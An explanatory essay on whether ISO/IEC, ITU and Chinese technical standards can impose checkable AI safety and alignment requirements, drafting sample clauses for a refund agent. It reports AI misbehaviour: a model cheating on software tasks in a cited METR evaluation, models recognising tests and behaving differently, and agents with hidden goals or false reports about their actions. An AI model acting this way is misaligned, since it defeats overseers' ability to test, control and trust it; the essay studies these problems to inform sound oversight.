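# Can technical standards carry AI alignment and safety requirements?

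## What technical standards are and how they are made

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules or characteristics for products, services or ways of working, so that many people can use the same ones repeatedly. Standards fix the size of a bank card and the thread on a bolt, for example. Few people ever read a standard, but they use products that follow them all day. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) cites a count of more than 250 technical standards behind a single laptop. Some of the organisations that standardise paper sizes and plugs now also write standards for artificial intelligence. Lawmakers, who seldom have the time or expertise to settle technical details, increasingly leave those details to these organisations.

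The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish jointly. It defines a standard as a document that people establish by consensus and a recognised body approves, and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use", with the aim of "the optimum degree of order in a given context". HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's national standards body, uses the same wording. Consensus and approval are requirements about procedure, so a weak or vague rule is still a standard if it has come through the right process. A company's announcement that it follows a standard therefore doesn't show that the standard is strict or precise.

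An authority adopts a law and everyone has to obey it, whereas standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding. A law can also refer to a standard and leave it voluntary. Under European law, for example, a company may ignore harmonised standards, but following one counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers. In HZN's glossary, a code of practice recommends ways of designing, making or maintaining something, while a technical specification prescribes technical requirements and should, where appropriate, name the procedure for checking whether a product meets them. Either kind of document can be a standard if it goes through consensus and approval, but it can also exist without them. A de facto standard skips this procedure and prevails because the market adopted it. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) gives Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray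 disc as examples.

### Kinds of standard

Terminology standards define words and symbols. The engine-overheating symbol on a dashboard usually comes from a standard list, so a driver can recognise it in a hired car abroad. Test method standards specify how to measure something. For example, a crash-test dummy has a standard height, weight and arrangement of sensors. American and European regulators use different dummies, so carmakers have to run at least two sets of tests.

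A performance standard sets a result that the product must achieve, usually with a test and a threshold. A screw-thread standard, for example, may specify the force that a bolted joint has to bear and let the maker choose the steel. Other standards prescribe the design itself, such as how to build a gas oven so that heat does not cause a leak. Management system standards cover an organisation's policies, roles and records rather than its products. One example is ISO 9001, a quality management standard to which many factories are certified. Compatibility standards let products from different makers work together, which is why one bank's card fits another bank's cash machine.

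Schiff makes a broader distinction between standards for processes and standards for outcomes. An auditor can easily verify that a company followed a process, but doing so may become a formality for the company. An outcome standard lets engineers find their own solution, but it can be hard to audit and easy to game.

### Why anyone follows a voluntary rule

When a great fire broke out in Baltimore in 1904, fire companies came to help from as far away as New York. Büthe and Mattli recount that many of the visiting crews stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Each town had chosen its own coupling, though none gained from being different. Economists call this a coordination problem. A standard that solves it is largely self-enforcing, because a town that departs from the agreed coupling hurts mainly itself, although the towns may quarrel bitterly beforehand over whose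 coupling to adopt.

Pollution works differently. Suppose two factories share a river, and a filter costs its owner 3 but gives each factory cleaner water worth 2. If both install filters, each gains 1 (4 minus 3). If only one does, it loses 1 and its neighbour gains 2. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each factory does better without a filter whatever its neighbour does, so neither installs one and neither gains anything. Publishing a filter standard doesn't change these payoffs, so someone outside has to change them, whether a regulator who fines polluters or a large customer who refuses to buy from them.

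Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, base their account of standards on the contrast between network effects, where the problem is coordination, and traditional externalities, where costs fall on outsiders and the problem is a prisoners' dilemma. They argue that different mixtures of private and public governance typically deal with each.

Many safety standards fall somewhere between the hose and the filter. A gas stove might kill its buyer, so she has her own reason to look for a mark showing that it meets a standard. Incentives in AI are similarly mixed. A developer whose model ignores instructions will lose customers, so it needs no outside pressure to fix the problem. But if a failure is rare and would mostly harm strangers, the developer pays for the testing while others get most of the benefit, and a standard alone gives it little reason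 to pay.

### The organisations

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, together produce about 80 per cent of international product standards, according to Büthe and Mattli. Both are non-governmental organizations whose members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany and SAC in China. Each national body gathers views within its country and casts the country's vote.

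International standards get part of their influence from trade law. In 1986 a Japanese safety association adopted a ski standard that no foreign manufacturer met, arguing that Japanese snow was different. Partly to prevent such trade barriers, the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member states to base technical laws on international standards whenever possible. A clause that ISO or IEC adopts can therefore become law in countries whose experts never saw a draft.

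ISO and IEC have a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, first met in Beijing in April 2018. ANSI runs the subcommittee's secretariat. By September 2024, SC 42 had published 32 documents and had 44 projects under way, with more than 800 experts taking part, according to its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). It has five working groups, which cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, applications and computational methods, and their heads came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

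The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is older than either parent body and, unlike them, is a United Nations agency. Its members are states, though companies can join its technical work, and it calls its standards Recommendations. Procedures vary between standards bodies, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds the same six broad stages in all of them, starting with a proposal that must show the work is needed.

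### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, set out the rules for ISO and IEC. Since 5 October 2026, a single edition, ISO/IEC (2026), has governed both organisations and JTC 1. For each committee, a country chooses whether to be a participating member (P-member), which must vote, or an observer (O-member), which may comment and attend meetings.

| Stage | Text | Who decides | Time |
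|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the P-members voting; four or five of them must also send experts | 12 weeks, or 8 |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group, by consensus | No set period |
| Committee | Committee draft | The chair, who judges whether P-members have reached consensus | 8 to 16 weeks a draft |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies, by vote | 12 weeks |
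| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies, by vote | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office, which corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks |

The working group develops most of a standard's content. Its members are mainly experts whom the P-members appoint, and they serve in a personal capacity, without instructions from their country. Many have employers with a stake in the result. Büthe and Mattli note that participants tend to come mainly from the firms that make the product, and that non-commercial interests are under-represented.

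Guide 2 defines consensus as general agreement, marked by "the absence of sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whose opposition is important enough to count, and they must try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they can record the objection and carry on, and the objector can appeal. If the chair doubts that a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may be enough.

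To pass each of the two formal ballots, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Each country has one vote, whatever its size or the number of AI companies it hosts. If 45 P-members vote, roughly the number SC 42 had in 2024, and nobody else does, the first requirement alone would allow 15 votes against, but the second allows only 11. Observers and other national bodies may also vote, and 15 extra votes in favour would raise the limit to 15 again.

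Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. A government that dislikes a draft for political reasons therefore has to find a technical objection for its negative vote to count. Once the final draft has gone out, the committee cannot change its technical content before the vote.

Companies and advocacy groups have no vote at any stage. Under the Directives, some international organisations hold category A liaison status, which lets them propose new work, send experts and comment. A research institute or charity that wants a particular clause in an AI standard can realistically pursue it only through this status or a seat in a national delegation.

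The consultation and voting periods in the table add up to 38 weeks, or 20 for a project that takes every permitted short cut by skipping the committee draft and going straight to print after a successful enquiry. The rest of a project's time goes to drafting and argument. Under the previous rules, the default path took up to 36 months and the fastest about nine, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge. ISO (2026) replaced the separate tracks with a single limit. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months is cancelled automatically, unless it obtains a single extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing test results with one another does not count towards the limit, which is sensible for any standard whose value depends on different testers getting the same answer.

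SC 42 took just over three years to develop ISO/IEC 42001, its management system standard for AI, which is near the upper end of the range. It approved the project in October 2020, and the standard came out in December 2023. Schiff counts this lag behind the technology among the main weaknesses of AI standards. Revision is also slow because a new edition goes through much the same stages as the first.

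A committee that is in a hurry or cannot agree can publish a lesser document instead of a full standard. A Technical Specification (here a specific ISO and IEC product, narrower than the general term above) suits a subject still in development. It may contain requirements and needs a two-thirds vote of the P-members. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need and requires only a simple majority, but it lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document. A Technical Report provides only information and contains no requirements, so a company cannot meaningfully claim to comply with one. All three have numbers that look much like those of full standards.

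### Safety and alignment as requirements

A requirement in a standard is a clause with the verb "shall", and anyone who claims to follow the standard must meet it. WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, written for standards work, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". A safety requirement for an AI system might read, "The system shall stop the robot arm within half a second of a person entering the work area." Someone has to decide that half a second is good enough, because no instrument can measure whether a risk is "unacceptable". ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) treats public policy as the responsibility of governments, and standards as something that may support that policy. But once the number is in the text, two laboratories can each time the arm with a stopwatch and should get the same result.

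Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and that people can still change it or switch it off. An alignment requirement might read, "The system shall not hide its actions from the people who supervise it, or resist their attempts to correct it." This covers the system's aims and its conduct in general, including when nobody is watching. There is no obvious way to measure compliance, because a model that behaves perfectly in a thousand tests may have learned to recognise tests rather than to be open with its supervisors.

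For technical standards to carry both sorts of requirement, a committee of some forty countries would have to agree on wording exact enough for independent assessors to check by a stated method and reach the same verdict. Developers would also need a reason to comply even where compliance costs them money and mostly protects other people. The robot-arm clause looks able to meet all these conditions. The most immediate obstacle for the alignment clause is the lack of an agreed test.

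## What the ISO/IEC and ITU standards on AI require

The robot-arm clause binds a product, while other clauses bind the organisation behind it or the people who test it. Most of the main AI documents from ISO, IEC and ITU either set requirements for organisations or set none, because they only define terms or give advice. A few cover what the AI system itself must be able to do.

### The management system standard

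ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation must manage its AI work if it claims to follow the standard. Its requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, apply to organisations of any size that provide or use products with AI in them, from the developer of a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) to a dental practice that uses a chatbot to book appointments. India adopted the text without changes, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) has the same clauses. ISO's management system standards share clause numbers and much of their wording, so a factory that already follows ISO 9001 will find the layout familiar.

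| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4 Context | Work out what its AI systems are for, which internal and outside issues affect them, who has a stake in them, and which activities the management system covers |
| 5 Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities |
| 6 Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives, and define how to assess and treat risks and how to assess effects on people and societies |
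| 7 Support | Provide competent staff, make them aware of the policy, and keep documents under control |
| 8 Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments from clause 6 at planned intervals, and again when something significant changes |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Decide what to measure, run internal audits, and have top management review the results |
| 10 Improvement | Correct any failure to meet a requirement, look for its causes, and keep improving the system |

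Clause 6 contains most of the requirements relevant to safety. The organisation must first set criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then assesses how each risk could affect the organisation, individuals and societies, estimates the likelihood where possible, and compares the result with its criteria. If a risk is too high, the organisation chooses measures, called controls, to reduce it. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. A separate impact assessment must cover the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse.

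Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose two companies sell a chatbot that answers medical questions. One tolerates one dangerous answer in a thousand, the other one in a million. Both can conform to the standard if they carry out their assessments, keep the records and act on the results. The AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so a law or contract may impose stricter limits, but the level of safety is then set by that law or contract rather than by the standard.

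Annex A lists 38 controls, ranging from recording where data came from to keeping event logs, at least while the system is in use. One requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's AI work, and the guidance on it recommends protection from reprisals. An organisation does not have to adopt all 38, but it must compare its own measures with the list and write a "statement of applicability" that justifies what it has included and left out. If it adopts the control on testing, it must define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems and specify criteria for using those methods. An auditor can check that the criteria exist and that staff follow them, but the organisation decides how demanding they are.

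ISO/IEC 42001 can carry an alignment requirement only if the developer writes it into its own objectives, for example that its assistant will not deceive the staff who supervise it. Clause 6 would then oblige the developer to monitor the objective, name somebody responsible and decide how to evaluate the results. But objectives have to be measurable only "if practicable", and the developer can rewrite them whenever it likes.

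Outside auditors can certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, which is part of its appeal to companies. Slovenia published the European edition, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page *Information technology* (2026). The European standards bodies have drafted a separate text, EN 18286, for the quality management duties in the EU's AI Act.

### Advice and vocabulary

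ISO/IEC 23894, a published standard, gives advice on managing AI risks that can help an organisation carry out clause 6. The OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, describes the standard as a companion to ISO 31000, the general guide to risk management. The standard's clauses on principles, framework and processes follow those of ISO 31000 and add material specific to AI. Annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, and show where the steps of risk management fit into the life of an AI system. Any organisation may adapt the advice to its circumstances, and one that follows only part of it is not in breach.

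ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines terms and concepts. Both ISO/IEC 42001 and the specification on controllability refer to it normatively, which makes its definitions part of their requirements. In April 2023, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 backed a request to make the text freely available, which makes sense for a vocabulary meant to be shared.

Definitions can widen or narrow a requirement without any change to the clause that contains it. Under ISO/IEC 22989, an AI system is controllable if a human "or another external agent" can intervene in its functioning. Because that agent may be another machine, a company that has one AI model supervise another can describe the supervised model as controllable even if no person is watching either. A committee that wanted to guarantee human control would have to specify "human" in its own clause.

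### Control and human oversight

SC 42 took up this definition in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200), a Technical Specification published in April 2024. It deals more directly with the behaviour of the AI system itself than the management system standard does. Its introduction presents it mainly as guidance for design and use, but one clause sets requirements, including some for systems that go on learning while in use. Other clauses cover levels of controllability, the handover of control between a machine and a person, and ways to test whether control works.

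The specification describes a system in terms of its states, such as idle, running or stopped. A state is safe if it neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states, including uncertain ones, count as unsafe. A system is out of control when it cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. Controllability is achievable if the system can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and if it "can accept and execute the control instructions from a controller" and change state as a result.

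The condition about instructions has no "shall", but a buyer could easily turn it into a requirement. If a shop used an AI agent to pay refunds and wanted a supervisor to be able to stop it at any time, an assessor would start with the design documents, which should list the agent's states, the points where somebody can intervene and who has the authority to do so. She would then send the stop instruction while the agent was idle, while it was checking a claim and while it was paying one. She would check the payment log to see how long the agent took to stop and whether any money left the account afterwards. She would repeat the trials with the network down and the server overloaded, because TS 8200 lists interrupted communication and limited resources among the reasons systems go out of control. She would also check that a person without authority could not stop the agent or, worse, restart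 it.

The assessor needs a number to reach a verdict, and the condition does not supply one. The shop might choose two seconds, with no new payment after the instruction. If the shop also wrote down a test procedure, a different assessor could repeat the trials and should reach the same verdict, which would make the requirement verifiable.

How much the trials prove depends on how the stop works. If it cuts off the agent's access to the payment system, the agent's inclinations hardly matter, and a few dozen successful trials are fairly persuasive. If it is a message that the agent is supposed to read and obey, the trials only sample the agent's behaviour, and an agent that behaves differently outside tests could pass them all. TS 8200 favours separating control from the AI, treating a controllable AI system as a combination of one system that does the AI work and another that provides the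 control. That is good engineering, but it does not address whether the AI would accept correction if the separate control failed.

The condition about showing the system's state has a similar limit. A system can meet it by displaying internal parameters or externally observable characteristics. The refund agent's log might show every payment but not what the agent is trying to achieve. A model with a hidden goal could meet both conditions as long as it stopped on command.

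ISO/IEC 42105 will extend TS 8200 to human oversight. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, a project page from Serbia's standards body, ISS, defines human oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems. Work began in August 2023, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). The enquiry ballot opened on 24 November 2025, and DIN took comments from the German public until 16 February 2026. The text was still a draft in May.

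ISO/IEC 42105 will outrank TS 8200 because it will be a full International Standard. But it is guidance, so companies cannot breach it the way they can breach the requirements in TS 8200.

### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly, such as a light beam that cuts the power to a factory press when a hand comes too close. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers functional safety where AI is involved. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) summarises the three arrangements in the report. AI may do the protective job itself, for example when a camera system recognises the hand. A conventional safeguard may protect people from a machine that AI controls, for example when the light beam guards an AI-controlled press. Or engineers may use AI to design the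 protective equipment.

Of these, the conventional safeguard is the easiest to write a verifiable requirement for, because the assessor can test the light beam without understanding the AI. But this works only where a simple sensor can detect the danger and the machine can always reach a safe state, such as a stopped press. A simple sensor cannot detect bad legal advice or a deliberate flaw in a thousand lines of code. When AI provides the protection, the assessor has to judge the model itself, and all the difficulties of testing it apply.

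TR 5469 is a Technical Report and so contains no requirements. The TS 22440 series, which BSI gives the same scope as the report, is meant to supply them. Part 1, "Requirements", entered SC 42's work programme on 6 May 2024, according to Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives examples of application. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Of all these documents, Part 1 is the most likely to bind an AI system's behaviour directly, but only where the system helps protect people from physical equipment or similar hazards, which excludes matters such as a chatbot's honesty.

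### Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI

Singapore hosted SC 42's April 2026 meeting and used it to promote ISO/IEC 42119-8, a document on benchmarking and red teaming. A benchmark scores a model's answers against criteria fixed in advance. In red teaming, people or other models improvise hostile prompts to find where a system fails. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) called the document the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI.

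The ballot to start the project had already closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*. The project will produce a Technical Specification, which ranks below a full standard. In mid-2026, ISO's page of the same title still listed the project at the first stage after approval, with a draft from the working group.

BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* justifies the project on the grounds that companies, governments and researchers test generative AI inconsistently, and that model developers themselves want a common method. The document will cover systems that take text and return text, such as chatbots, summarisers and code generators. It will contain requirements and guidance on assessing their quality, which here includes safety, and on analysing, interpreting and documenting the results. These requirements would apply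 to the tester, who could follow the specification fully even if the model did badly in every test. A separate project, ISO/IEC TS 25568, deals with the risks of generative AI.

The proposal excludes specific quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts. If a tester tries 30 prompts and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence). After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. These limits assume that the prompts are a random sample of real use, but red teamers deliberately choose unusual ones. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same specification and both report "no failures found" on very different evidence. This makes the comparable results that the proposal promises hard to achieve unless the laboratories or their customers agree on the numbers separately.

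Users would also have to decide what score is good enough. There are good reasons not to fix one, since a wrong answer from a recipe chatbot matters less than one from a medical chatbot, and any list of prompts would soon be out of date. A common procedure would still be useful, because testers would have to document what they did and outsiders could see how thorough a test was.

The red teaming in Part 8 covers only attacks through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model. A companion document, TS 42119-7, is meant to give guidance on red teaming for all types of AI system. It became a registered project on 15 April 2025, according to ISS. The examples in the Part 8 proposal do not include agents that operate software for hours on a user's behalf, although such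 agents can do more damage than a chatbot.

### ITU's recommendations and resolutions

ITU's standards sector deals with telecommunications, and most of its AI recommendations concern networks, multimedia and the equipment behind them. Recommendation Y.3172, from 2019, describes an architecture for using machine learning in mobile and other networks. Recommendation F.748.11, from 2020, explains how to benchmark chips that run neural networks. Such standards help operators connect their systems or buyers compare processors, but they have little to do with whether a model pursues what its users intend.

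ITU's governing meetings have given AI more prominence, but their resolutions place no requirements on companies. In October 2024, the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which sets the programme of ITU's standardization sector every four years, met in New Delhi and adopted its first resolution on AI. The resolution directs the sector's standards work on AI in support of telecommunications and information technology. Such resolutions instruct ITU's staff and study groups and invite governments to act.

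ITU, ISO and IEC then held a joint summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, for which they expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) announced that they had issued the Seoul Statement there. The first of its four commitments, according to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), is to include "socio-technical dimensions" in standards, meaning the social setting in which people use a technology. Another is to deepen understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), a paper for its standardisation advisory group, described the statement as the summit's main outcome. The commitments cover the three organisations' own work. They might lead committees to invite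 more lawyers and sociologists, but they place no requirements on developers until a committee writes them into a standard.

ITU's highest body, the plenipotentiary conference, met in November 2026. Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that 179 member states took part and agreed on priorities, including AI, that will determine ITU's work programmes. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, governments agreed to advance AI standards. This agreement can lead to new recommendations over the next four years, but it does not itself set a test or a limit for any AI system.

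Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* describes an AI standards database of more than 700 entries, shared by ITU, ISO, IEC and other organisations such as IEEE, an engineers' association. The database includes technical reports as well as standards, so the total is a poor measure of how many requirements exist.

### Which documents set a pass mark

The standards set no pass marks for behaviour, meaning results that an AI system has to reach, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers. This is partly deliberate. ISO/IEC JTC 1 recorded that SC 42 has designated ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and TR 5469 as horizontal documents, meant to serve every industry. A failure rate that is acceptable in a music recommender would be far too high for a surgical robot, so a single figure would not suit both. SC 42's job includes guiding the committees that write standards for particular applications,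 and those committees are better placed to choose figures. General-purpose models complicate this division of labour, because the same model may both recommend music and give medical advice.

| Type | Document | What it binds | Status | Pass mark for behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | ISO/IEC 22989 | The meaning of words in other standards | Published 2022 | No |
| Guidance | ISO/IEC 23894 (risk) | Nothing | Published | No |
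| Guidance | ISO/IEC 42105 (human oversight) | Nothing | Draft in May 2026 | No |
| Technical report | ISO/IEC TR 5469 (functional safety) | Nothing | Published January 2024 | No |
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | Published December 2023 | No; the organisation sets its own criteria |
| System design | ISO/IEC TS 8200 (controllability) | The system's ability to accept control | Published April 2024 | None in its conditions for controllability |
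| System design | ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 (functional safety) | Systems with a role in protecting people | Registered May 2024 | Not settled |
| Test method | ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 (generative AI) | The tester | Early draft in mid-2026 | No; the proposal excludes quantitative details |
| Networks and media | ITU recommendations such as Y.3172 | Mostly network and equipment design | Published | No mark for alignment |
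| Declaration | Seoul Statement | ISO, IEC and ITU themselves | Issued December 2025 | No |

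## Writing an alignment property as a requirement that can be checked

ISO and IEC committees must follow the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, which define a requirement as an expression of "objectively verifiable criteria". Clause 5.5 adds that "only those requirements that can be verified shall be included". It forbids phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. It also forbids committees to specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can confirm the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee is no substitute. This wording is from the 2018 edition, and the current edition, from 2021, keeps the rule.

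Under clause 5.5, a committee can require an alignment property, such as honesty or the absence of hidden goals, only if it knows a test for that property. Without a test, it may only recommend the property, using "should" instead of "shall".

### What a checkable clause needs

The drafting rules imply most of a checklist. First, a clause needs a defined term, since two assessors who understand "dangerous" differently will reach different verdicts. Alignment research gives committees limited help with definitions. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 on how language models should behave in society. Annotators labelled the target behaviour in each paper from its title and abstract, and their most frequent label was "underspecified". Some of these papers may have defined the behaviour in the main text, but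 the annotators also found that researchers used words such as "values", "safety" and "fairness" in quite different senses.

The clause also needs an observable quantity, something an assessor can count, time or weigh. The Directives use a piece of furniture to explain the difference between design and performance requirements. "The table shall have four wooden legs" prescribes a design, whereas a performance requirement describes what the table must withstand. Committees must choose performance requirements whenever possible. For alignment they have little choice, since nobody knows a design that guarantees an honest model. They therefore need to find a measurable quantity for alignment that is equivalent to the load on the table.

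A second assessor should be able to repeat the test and reach the same verdict. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (2025) separates the test method from the requirement, so a committee has to write the requirement and either write the method or cite another standard that contains it.

Requiring a threshold to be justified is stricter than what the Directives impose. "The system shall refuse 73 per cent of dangerous requests" could satisfy clause 5.5 even if nobody could explain why the figure was 73. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, counts acceptable levels of risk among the five core components of an effective AI standard, and would measure them against real alternatives rather than zero risk. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the alternative might be a nurse on the telephone or no advice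 at all, and these would lead to very different limits.

Finally, the clause has to state which changes to a model invalidate an earlier test result. A steel bolt changes little in the year after its test, but a developer can retrain a model overnight and keep its name. The Directives' rule on verifiability does not mention updates, but an outdated result gives little more assurance than a manufacturer's guarantee, which the rule does not accept.

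### Five draft clauses

Suppose a hardware shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions and pay refunds, and a committee tries to write one clause for each of five properties.

For dangerous requests, the clause could read: "The agent shall refuse at least 99 per cent of the requests drawn from list A and at most 2 per cent of those drawn from list B." List A contains dangerous requests, such as which cleaning products to mix to make a poisonous gas. List B contains harmless requests that look similar, such as which products never to store together. The lists define which requests count as dangerous, and the assessor can tell from the agent's replies whether it refused. She needs a rule for mixed replies, such as a warning followed by the instructions for making the gas. She also needs new requests for the test, because a developer who has seen the lists can train the agent on them.

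The 99 per cent is harder to defend, because an attacker who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on what the answer contains, so the committee would probably want different limits for poison gas and for picking locks.

Stopping on command is easier to write as a requirement that can be checked. The standard could say, "The agent shall stop within two seconds of an instruction from an authorised person, and shall start no new action until an authorised person restarts it." An assessor can time this from the payment log, as in the refund trials described under TS 8200. The committee can also justify the two-second limit. If the agent pays at most five refunds a second and none above €50, the delay costs at most €500, and the shop can decide whether it accepts that.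 If a separate switch cuts the agent off from the payment system, the test result should still hold after a model update. If stopping depends on the agent obeying the instruction, the assessor must repeat the trials after every update.

The obvious way to word an honesty requirement is "The agent shall not tell a user anything that it believes to be false." This gives a tester nothing to measure, because there is no agreed way to determine what a model believes. Counting wrong answers measures accuracy rather than honesty. For example, an agent might call a glue waterproof because its information is wrong or because it is trying to clear old stock, and the customer would see the same sentence in both cases.

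A committee could limit an honesty requirement to statements that can be checked against a record: "Of the agent's statements about its own actions, no more than one in 1,000 shall contradict the activity log." An assessor can compare "I have sent your refund" with the log, and the committee could base the limit on how often human staff make such false reports. The clause would catch a common and annoying kind of falsehood, but an agent that lied about anything other than its own actions could still pass.

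A direct clause on hidden goals would read, "The agent shall not pursue any goal that it conceals from the shop or the developer." Assessors could only look for indirect signs, such as the agent behaving better when it recognises a test, and they would then have to establish when it has recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared two AI judges that read models' outputs for signs of such recognition. For two of the models, the judges disagreed about roughly half of the outputs in which the stricter judge found no awareness. Part of the disagreement came from their instructions. The stricter judge counted only evidence connected with evaluation or observation, while the other gave high scores to long reasoning about the task itself. Better instructions could fix that part, but no judge of written reasoning can detect awareness that the model does not write down.

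The last clause, "The agent shall carry out each task as the user intended", raises the question of who decides what the user intended. She can rate the result afterwards, but this measures her satisfaction, and she may not know that the agent cut a corner. An assessor could instead set tasks with written rules and count breaches. Cheating made it difficult for METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed software tasks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the final measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated those attempts. Software is a fairly favourable case because an assessor can run a program to see whether it works, whereas customers in a shop give much vaguer instructions.

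| Clause | Defined term | Observable quantity | Repeatable test | Justified threshold | Valid after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | Yes, through the lists | Yes, refusals | Yes, with fresh questions and a rule for mixed replies | Only with an estimate of attempts and harm | After a retest |
| Stopping on command | Yes | Yes, seconds and logged actions | Yes | Yes, from the most the agent can do before it stops | Yes with a separate switch, otherwise after a retest |
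| Honesty, for reports on its own actions only | Yes | Yes, contradictions with the log | Yes, if the log is reliable | Partly, by comparison with staff | After a retest |
| No hidden goals | No agreed definition | No, only indirect signs | No | No | No, since there is no test to repeat |
| Pursuing the user's intent | No, it varies with the user | Partly, breaches of written rules | Partly, as verdicts depend on how assessors treat cheating | No | Only for the tasks retested |

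### China's numerical pass marks

A clause much like the one on refusals is already in force in China. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), usually known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public, and mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, though its introduction gives it a role in the filing and registration of AI services.

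Clause 5.2 requires that at least 90 per cent of a model's output be free of 31 listed risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for sensitive services such as medical information. The 90 per cent threshold applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a provider cannot reach it by adding a filter.

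An annex describes how to test this.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Content, checked by keywords or classifiers | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

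The last two tests work as a pair, like lists A and B. A model that refused everything would pass the first of them and fail the second. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a provider cannot pass by having the model avoid politics. However, the annex is "for reference", so the refusal rates are formally part of a suggested method, while the 90 per cent is part of a requirement.

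The standard does fairly well on the checklist, and much better than the ISO/IEC documents on pass marks. An assessor can observe the quantity and compare it with a number. The definitions are looser, because several lists end with an open category such as "other types of discriminatory content". The annex has instructions for building a question bank and recording how assessors will recognise each risk, but no common set of questions. A provider with an easy bank could get a better score than a competitor with a hard one, even if both used the same model.

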